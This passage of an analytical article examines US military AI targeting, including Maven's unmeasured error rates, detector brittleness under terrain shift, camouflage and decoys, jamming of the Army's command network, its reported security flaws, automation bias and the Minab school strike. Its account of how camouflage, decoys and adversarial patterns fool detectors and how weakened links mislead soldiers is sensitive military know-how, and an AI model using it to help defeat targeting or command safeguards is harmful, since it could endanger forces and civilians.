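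The public may also see less of what the office finds. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have asked Hegseth to justify classifying test reports that used to be unclassified, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. When such a report is classified, the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time, as noted in an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

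### The missing error rates

No publicly available figure shows how often Maven's recommendations are wrong in operations. The old accuracy figures for its detectors concern objects in images, and the wartime figures give only numbers of targets and times in minutes. The most useful figures would be the share of recommendations that staff rejected, with their reasons, and the share of accepted recommendations that later proved mistaken.

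The Pentagon could fairly easily collect data on how often users accept the machine's plans, because software can log what they do with each suggestion. Measuring how often the plans are right is much harder. A strike can succeed despite a poor plan or fail despite a good one. The military often cannot tell for weeks what it hit, and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out.

Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since an enemy who knew that a tool failed under cloud would wait for cloudy weather. But an overall error rate, without the conditions that cause the errors, would reveal much less, and it would be very useful to Congress as it decides on the Maven request. If the plans behind 1% of the roughly 13,000 strikes in the main Iran campaign were wrong, about 130 strikes were mistaken. At 3%, the number would be about 390.

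## Brittleness: failure in conditions the system was not built for

An overall error rate for Maven would describe only the conditions in which somebody measured it. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail sharply when conditions differ from those its makers designed and tested it for. Suppose the Army has to choose between two programs that look for missile launchers in drone video:

| | Launchers found in summer woods | Launchers found in snow |
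|---|---|---|
| Program A | 98% | 40% |
| Program B | 90% | 85% |

Program A is both more reliable and more brittle than Program B. It would find more launchers in a trial held in July. Over a year with snow on the ground 10% of the time, it would still find more on average, 92% of the launchers to B's 90%. B would find more only if snow lay on the ground for more than about 15% of the year.

But those averages assume that launchers move regardless of the weather. An enemy who learned of A's weakness would move them when it snowed, and A would then find 40% of them. A civilian engineer can usually treat the weather as random, but in war the opponent chooses some of the conditions a system faces.

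A brittle program may also give no warning that it is failing. In the earlier data fusion example, where one vehicle in ten was a launcher, a flagged vehicle had a 50% chance of being a launcher. If in snow the detector flags 60% of launchers and 30% of other vehicles, that chance falls to 18%. The screen will still show 50% if the software calculates it from the summer error rates.

### New terrain and new equipment

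Distribution shift is a difference between the data a program learned from and the data it is used on. It causes errors because a program learns whatever details distinguish its training examples, including details unrelated to the target.

Programs that identify vehicles in radar images score about 99% on the standard test of MSTAR, a well-known American set of such images, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026). All the MSTAR vehicles stood in a single grass field. In earlier research, a network trained only on the background still identified vehicles better than chance, so some of the 99% may come from recognizing the grass rather than the vehicles.

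The paper also tests how accuracy changes with the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground. Accuracy depended on how far the new angle was from the nearest one in the training data, not on how many angles the data covered. A program trained on vehicles seen from 15, 16 and 17 degrees may therefore do worse at 40 degrees than one trained only on views from 35. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives a physical reason: even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly.

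Programs do much worse without any military training data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Extra training on civilian drone footage from China raised its score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on ground views from 29.7 to 21.9.

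Those scores make the detectors look somewhat worse than they were, because some of the errors were boxes that left out a tank's barrel, which would hardly matter to a commander. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. Maven's detectors were trained on military data, so the result is weak evidence of their accuracy. But it shows that a force cannot simply download a good detector when a war starts.

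Some programs can avoid large drops in accuracy when conditions change. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs that look for landmines on the ground. All of them lost accuracy outside their training conditions, but the most robust fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, out of a maximum of 1. A program's design seemed to matter more than its size, so buying a bigger model may not help.

Countries hide their newest equipment, so war supplies little data on it, and Semafor cites a warning that this can make military AI unreliable. The enemy vehicles that Western researchers can film tend to be old. The French and Norwegian footage included T-62 and T-72 tanks, which are Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Combat footage is also a biased sample because it leaves out the vehicles that hid successfully.

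New terrain is easier to prepare for, since satellites can photograph it in peacetime. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used an image generator to adapt detectors to a new region. They needed full labels only for the old region; for the new one, people marked whether each picture contained a vehicle, which takes far less work than drawing boxes. Detectors trained with the generated images did 4% to 23% better than those trained only on the old region. The new datasets showed ordinary cars in New Zealand and Utah, so the method still needs testing on vehicles whose crews are trying to hide.

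When nobody has data for retraining, another remedy is to catch the errors. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built aerial image sets with six kinds of simulated weather, partly to test methods that flag a detector's probable mistakes. Such a warning would at least prompt an analyst to look again.

Testers can also look for brittleness before a system is fielded, but they need to test it in the conditions it will operate in. DOT&E reports that the test plans it reviews often cover too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions.

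### Deception

An enemy chooses camouflage because it works, unlike snow, which affects both sides. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its score, which combines naming the vehicle correctly with drawing an accurate box around it, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100.

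They then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 lost points, and did not lower the score on vehicles without camouflage. The table shows the results by type. Multispectral camouflage is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
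|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plus photographs with black bars across them | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Plus generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Plus generated camouflage, after training the generator on real examples | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Even crude black bars helped against foliage and netting, probably because they taught the detector to recognise a vehicle from its visible parts. The generator had probably seen plenty of leaves and nets but little multispectral camouflage, and its poor imitations of that material seem to have made the detector slightly worse. Fourteen real examples were enough to reverse the loss. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so small differences in the multispectral column may be chance. Still, the pattern suggests that synthetic data prepares a detector for camouflage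 the data's makers already know about.

The researchers also ran short of data, finding camouflaged photographs of only 7 of their 15 vehicle types and multispectral photographs of only 4. Their photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle stayed visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as a howitzer and a tank. Such a mistake would give weapon-matching software the wrong target value but would not hide the vehicle. Camouflage may well hide a vehicle from a drone several kilometres away, but the test did not cover that case.

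Decoys cause the opposite error, because the detector correctly recognises the shape of something that isn't a weapon. Suppose an enemy has 20 launchers and 80 good decoys, and a camera program flags 90% of each. That makes 18 launchers and 72 decoys, so only one flagged object in five is a real launcher. A second camera program with similar training would flag the same decoys and add almost no information. A different kind of sensor, such as one that measures heat, might keep 90% of the flagged launchers and reject 75% of the decoys. That would leave about 16 launchers and 18 decoys, so nearly half of the remaining objects would be real launchers.

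Researchers have also shown that specially designed patterns can make an image program mislabel an object that a person would recognise at once. Training on such patterns helps against the known ones, and checking one kind of sensor against another also helps. False text is also a risk now that language models summarise reports. *'California jammin'* (2026) reports that the regiment that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin, the Army's desert training centre in California, has added AI-generated disinformation to its jamming and drones. Captain Jake Thomas, who heads the regiment's information warfare staff, said it was seeing "an over-reliance on technology" in visiting units "many times over".

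### Lost connections

A unit that loses its link keeps the last picture it received, which becomes less accurate by the minute. Jamming, a damaged satellite or a cyberattack can cut the link. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used.

How much a lost link matters depends on where the software keeps its data and makes its plans.

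| What happens | Central design | Distributed design |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | One picture, and one plan for all weapons | Several local pictures, and often a slightly worse plan |
| One unit loses its link | It has an old picture and gets no new plans | It works from its own sensors |
| The headquarters or data centre fails | Every unit loses the shared picture | The other units carry on |
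| The network splits in two | Only the half with the centre can plan | Both halves can plan, but may choose the same target |

Mammadov and colleagues, who designed the auction method for assigning weapons, call a central command node a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck. Central designs also save less radio traffic than they might seem to, because every unit still has to report to the centre. An army can combine central and local designs, planning centrally while the links work and using local copies when they fail.

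The Army has tested the resilience of its Next Generation Command and Control prototype, with good early results. In one exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, the system rerouted data under jamming so well that the Army had to switch off some features to put it under stress, according to Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*. An Army evaluation of tests in January and February 2026 also found the communications resilient but noted that they were "not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

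The exercise Ivy Mass in May was a harder test. The Army used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams against the 4th Infantry Division, and because American rules forbid GPS jamming on home soil, it used other devices to imitate it. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the opposing side did best when it weakened the division's links without cutting them. Soldiers who lost their links entirely knew they were under attack and switched on their jamming-detection equipment, but those with a poor connection suspected a fault and spent their time troubleshooting.

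A poor network link is easy to mistake for a software problem. Networks split long messages into packets. If a link loses one packet in ten, a text that fits into a single packet arrives on the first attempt 90% of the time, but an image that needs 20 packets arrives complete only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The soldier therefore sees that texts work and images do not.

The Army is developing algorithms that look for patterns in the network's behaviour and tell users whether they are facing a breakdown or an attack. Practising against simulated jamming also helps. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026), an Army account, describes a small device that sits in a vehicle's cables and imitates jamming without transmitting. Units then work through a list of backup links. Reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. Major General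 Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said "We're not going to tech our way out of this problem" and attributed much of the solution to tactics, such as moving to higher ground.

One of those tactics is dispersal. Armies have learned from the war in Ukraine to spread out so that drones and missiles find fewer targets in one place, and the opposing commander at Ivy Mass recommended being "uncomfortably dispersed". Ellis credits the new network with making this possible. But the further apart units are, the more they depend on the network to act together, so they have more to lose from jamming.

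Connections also fail without enemy interference. In July about 10,000 soldiers took the prototype to Fort Irwin, where hardware overheated and connection problems were "semi-frequent", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

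The trials are good evidence that the prototype can survive some jamming and that its users need training to handle the rest. They provide much less evidence about the shared picture, and none of these accounts gives a figure for how old or how wrong it became when links were poor. After the winter tests, the Army's evaluators put off assessing how the data layer and the cloud interact over poor links until later events. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the simulators that supported the July exercise could not yet fully imitate a degraded network, and that their director hoped for a better model by the next experiment.

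### Shared failure

When many units use the same data layer, AI model or supplier, one fault can reach all of them. On 24 July 2025, a software failure rather than an attack cut connections to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink was down along the entire front.

Six weeks later, an internal memo warned of similar dependence in the Army's prototype. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the system, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk", because an enemy was likely to be able to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high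 risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

In the system Chiulli described, a single stolen password would give the enemy access to everything. Suppose each of a division's 10,000 users has a one in 10,000 chance of losing a password to the enemy during a campaign. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Restricting each account to what its owner needs would limit the enemy to one person's files. Without a log, nobody could trace what the intruder had read or changed.

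Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, called the memo part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army had worked with the developer to sort and reduce them by early October. These replies are plausible, since a security review is meant to find such flaws and the prototype was only months old. But Chiulli had also complained about how the flaws got in. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a passage in which Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

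The Army has since changed that process. By August 2026, officials told Axios, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the system, and security teams kept scanning it afterwards. In one recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while people investigated. These measures directly address the complaint about unchecked applications. The public account comes from the officials in charge and is less clear on whether the Army has fully fixed access and logging.

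Independent assessments of other systems give some reason for caution. In the year to September 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems would survive attack and found that 6 would, 4 would not and 2 would in part. Cyber weaknesses were the main cause of failure. Half the systems passed, up from 30% over the previous nine years, but testers sometimes had to leave certain networks out of their tests, so they may have missed some weaknesses.

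The Army can isolate one application because the system has more than 40 others, but it cannot isolate the common data layer, because all the applications depend on it. Until this summer, Anduril and Lockheed Martin were testing separate versions of the system in two divisions. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer, with Lockheed helping to implement it. Divisions can now share data more easily, but a flaw in one division's data layer will probably exist in every other division's. Such a flaw could affect units that are far apart. In May, before that decision, the 25th Infantry Division ran sensors, fires and airspace management through one data platform from Hawaii, the Philippines and the mainland United States at the same time, according to DVIDS (2026), the Pentagon's media service.

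### Whether networks make forces more robust

Supporters of JADC2 argue that a network makes a force harder to break, because another sensor or shooter can replace one that fails. In the earlier example, this redundancy raised the kill web's chance of a working chain from 51% to 94%. But John Breitenbach of RTI warns that spreading data also gives an enemy more places to get in. "The minute you spread data across more networks", he told Military Embedded Systems, "you expand the attack surface".

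Both claims can be true, because a backup protects only against failures it does not share with the system it backs up. Suppose three sensors watch the same area and each misses 10% of targets. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same target 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they fail for the same reason, such as camouflage that was absent from their shared training data, all three can miss the same 10%.

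Most real cases lie in between. In the table, each sensor still misses 100 of 1,000 targets, but some of those misses have a common cause that hides the target from all the sensors at once.

| Targets hidden by a common cause, out of 1,000 | Missed by all three sensors | Missed by all four, if the force adds another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

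A shared cause of failure that affects only 1% of targets makes the three sensors about eleven times more likely to all miss the same target. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind then hardly helps, but adding one with different weaknesses helps much more. If a radar tends to miss exactly the targets that a camera finds, the pair can do better than two sensors that fail independently.

The same reasoning applies to headquarters. Suppose ten headquarters each run their own software, which is down 5% of the time. On average, half a headquarters is out of action, but all ten practically never fail together. If they switch to one shared system that is down only 1% of the time, the average falls to a tenth of a headquarters. But all ten are now out at once for about three and a half days a year, and an enemy who can cause the failure will choose when it happens.

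The shared system is clearly better on average. Whether it is better in a war depends on how far headquarters can cover for one another. If one of ten fails, the other nine can often do its work, but none is left to help if all ten fail together. The claim that networks make forces more robust therefore holds for losses that strike one unit at a time, such as broken radios and destroyed drones. It is much weaker for failures that can affect many units at once, such as a bad software update, a stolen administrator's password or a gap in a common model's training.

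Armies can reduce the shared risk, but each method has drawbacks. They can install each update in one division and wait before sending it to the rest, although this leaves known security flaws open for longer. They can keep a second model or supplier in use, which means paying twice and maintaining more converters between systems. They can also practise working by hand, using tools such as whiteboards that share no code with the data layer. Manual work is slow, however, and the new software has changed how many people are available to do it. If 20 people with Maven really can do the work of 2,000, a corps that has cut its staff to match could do only about 1% of the job by hand when Maven fails.

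## Human approval and whether it catches errors

Cutting staff because Maven does their work also leaves fewer people to notice when the software is wrong. The Pentagon's standard assurance is that people make the decision in every strike, but a person approving a strike catches an error only if they look for that kind of error and have the information and time to find it.

### Four degrees of automation

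In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Four degrees are enough to sort command software:

| The machine | The person has to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Find the target and choose the weapon | Delta's shared map |
| Recommends | Accept, change or reject a proposal | Maven's ranked lists, GIS Arta, Agent Network as the Pentagon describes it |
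| Assigns unless vetoed | Notice a mistake and stop it in time | Aegis and the Patriot air defence system in their automatic modes |
| Assigns and fires | Set the limits beforehand | Israel's Harpy drone, which searches an area for radars and dives into them |

What happens when the person does nothing matters most. If an officer is too busy to review one in ten proposed strikes, a program that needs approval to fire drops those strikes, good and bad alike, while a program that fires unless vetoed carries them out unreviewed.

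Weapons that need no link to an operator after launch are still fairly rare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous but also says that no country has fielded a drone that handles the whole task alone, so the V2U is probably only partly autonomous. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He added that people must first be confident it will use violence only where they intend.

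Officials usually describe a system in which someone approves each strike as having a "human in the loop". The phrase gives the person's place in the sequence but leaves out what the person checks. Take a building that a database lists as a barracks but which is now a school:

| The reviewer confirms that | Using | Does this catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates match the database | The database | No |
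| There is a building at the coordinates | Any image | No |
| The weapon suits the building | Weapons tables | No |
| The building is still in military use | A recent image or another fresh source | Probably |
| The expected harm to civilians is not excessive | Knowledge of who is inside and when | Only if that knowledge does not come from the same database |

The strike would still hit the school even if three people each did one of the first three checks correctly. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that she also doubted whether a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

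### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

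The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official stressed to Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out. It also does not set a minimum for "appropriate", such as a number of minutes or a list of facts the person must see.

Software that recommends targets largely falls outside the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, for two reasons. First, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs functions "in weapon systems", which people usually take to mean the missile or drone and not the program that draws up the target list. Second, when an officer approves a proposed target, an operator has selected it, so the system does not meet the directive's definition of autonomous, even if the officer looked at the proposal for five seconds. The law of war and the military's ordinary targeting procedures still apply, but neither was written for a program that sorts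 a thousand possible targets in minutes.

CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons to include software that commands weapons. Its proposed wording still covers only systems that select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would exclude Maven because a person approves each strike. But CSIS also writes that the change would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and would include Maven. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a smaller change. It argues that officials and commentators confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that an update could define them more precisely.

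On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in memorandum NSPM-11 to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the rule on 16 September, and the Pentagon seems not to have published a revision as of early December.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum followed a dispute over who may limit military AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, AP reported.

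NSPM-11 turned the government's position into policy. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it calls for contract clauses that prevent companies from disabling an AI system or blocking its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers for how its forces fight, and that a commander cannot base plans on software that a company might withdraw mid-operation. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the main US directive prohibits no weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite it in three months. A contract was one of the few documents that could have set a firm limit.

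Neither position does much to restrict software that recommends strikes for people to approve. Claude served as a reasoning layer within Maven during the Iran war, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Because people approved the strikes, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prohibited that use.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

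In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch an automated aid's errors. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Half also had an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events it missed, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were always correct.

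In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their choice 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

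Most participants in that study deferred to the robot even though they had no evidence that it was any good. The images were hard to remember, and someone who is guessing has reason to take advice. Trained analysts with a picture in front of them should do better.

Knowing a little about AI may make the problem worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI, and they could change their answers. Descriptions of how well the adviser had been tested also varied. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so officers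 may respond differently. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a one-day course on Maven would make its users more careful.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. On 23 March 2003, a US battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were broad and covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, not just those Iraq might have had.

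The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the launch. They had received no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The board also criticised their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had given them too little practice in spotting false alarms.

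Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crews had become more cautious after the Tornado and kept their launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. By this account, the crew thought the system would wait for a person to approve the launch, but it was set to fire unless someone stopped it.

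A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suits an attack by many missiles at once. But during the main fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile, and at that ratio even a very small chance of mistaking a jet for a missile leads to deaths. The board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it.

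It also found that Patriot lacked good links to other air defence systems. This is a point in favour of JADC2, because a crew that had seen the Tornado on a shared picture might not have fired.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the research group identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Iranian officials have given higher totals.

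The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. This account of the American side comes mainly from officials involved in it, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for an article the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. They described a build-up of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. Amnesty International dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

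In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command officers drew up the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the same newspaper found targeting staff had used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported or too coarse, or nobody looked closely. The unreleased report may show which explanation is correct.

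In late February the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The order left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with many other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes before this attack.

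Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why. This looks like an error of omission, since the staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the target was sound.

An entry with no warning looks the same on the screen whether or not the program checks for out-of-date entries. If 5% of database entries are out of date and the program flags 80% of those without false alarms, an unflagged entry has about a 1% chance of being out of date. If the program does not check, the chance stays at 5%.

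Hegseth had largely removed another check by cutting the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. The Biden administration had expanded the teams after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

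### Palantir, the United Nations and the missing report

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to rely on tools like Maven in ways the contract does not describe.

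This is a reasonable defence against blame for the database entry, but a less convincing account of the product's safety, since Palantir has staff inside Central Command's headquarters and is well placed to learn what users wrongly believe about its software. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. One person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

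On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission judged that the failure to update the targeting database and confirm the building's use went beyond negligence, and that the United States had acted recklessly because it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

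The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof. The officials' account supports the mission's view that the United States failed to verify the target. Recklessness depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. The 2019 note shows that one analyst had noticed changes, but not that anyone in the approval chain had read the note.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department dismissed the findings as not credible. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

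According to the officials, the inquiry began in March and has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, and there has been no sign of its release since. The House's draft defence policy bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

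### What would have differed without AI

US target reviews have also missed errors made without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to propose a nearby Yugoslav arms agency as the target. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency's method for locating the building was flawed, the databases for checking targets still had the embassy at its old address, and the reviews caught neither problem.

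The steps that led to Minab can be compared with what would probably have happened without Maven:

| Step | Without Maven |
|---|---|
| The database lists the school as a military site | The same |
| The 2019 note sits in a separate system | The same |
| Staff prepare the target list in minutes | They take hours or days, so they check fewer targets or need more people |
| Staff expect software to flag old data | They have no such expectation, though they may assume that another office has checked |
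| No civilian-harm specialist looks at the site | The same, because this was a decision about staff and planning |

AI therefore did not cause the original error. The argument that Maven contributed depends on how quickly the list was produced and what staff believed about the software. Both are plausible, but the evidence for them is second-hand, and the officials may prefer an explanation that spreads the blame. A rushed staff in 2003 might well have hit the same building.

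More automation might also have prevented the strike. The analyst's note did not reach the targeting staff because it sat in an isolated system, which is the problem JADC2 is supposed to solve. Software is also good at comparing old and new satellite images. But before the war, nobody had connected those systems or, as far as public accounts show, used Maven to make such comparisons. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

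Several small changes to the approval process can together let many more errors through. If three independent checks each catch half of all out-of-date entries, one entry in eight gets past all of them. If one check is then removed, and trust in the software reduces the share another catches from 50% to 20%, the share of entries that gets through more than triples, to 40% (0.8 × 0.5). This can happen without anyone making a mistake that would stand out in an inquiry.

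### How a better machine can lead to more bad strikes

The number of bad strikes that survive review is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share of proposals that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. Better software lowers e. But reviewers who see fewer mistakes may trust it more and check less, which lowers c.

| Wrong proposals among 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Bad strikes |
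|---|---|---|
| 60 (6%) | 80% | 12 |
| 30 (3%) | 80% | 6 |
| 30 (3%) | 60% | 12 |
| 30 (3%) | 40% | 18 |

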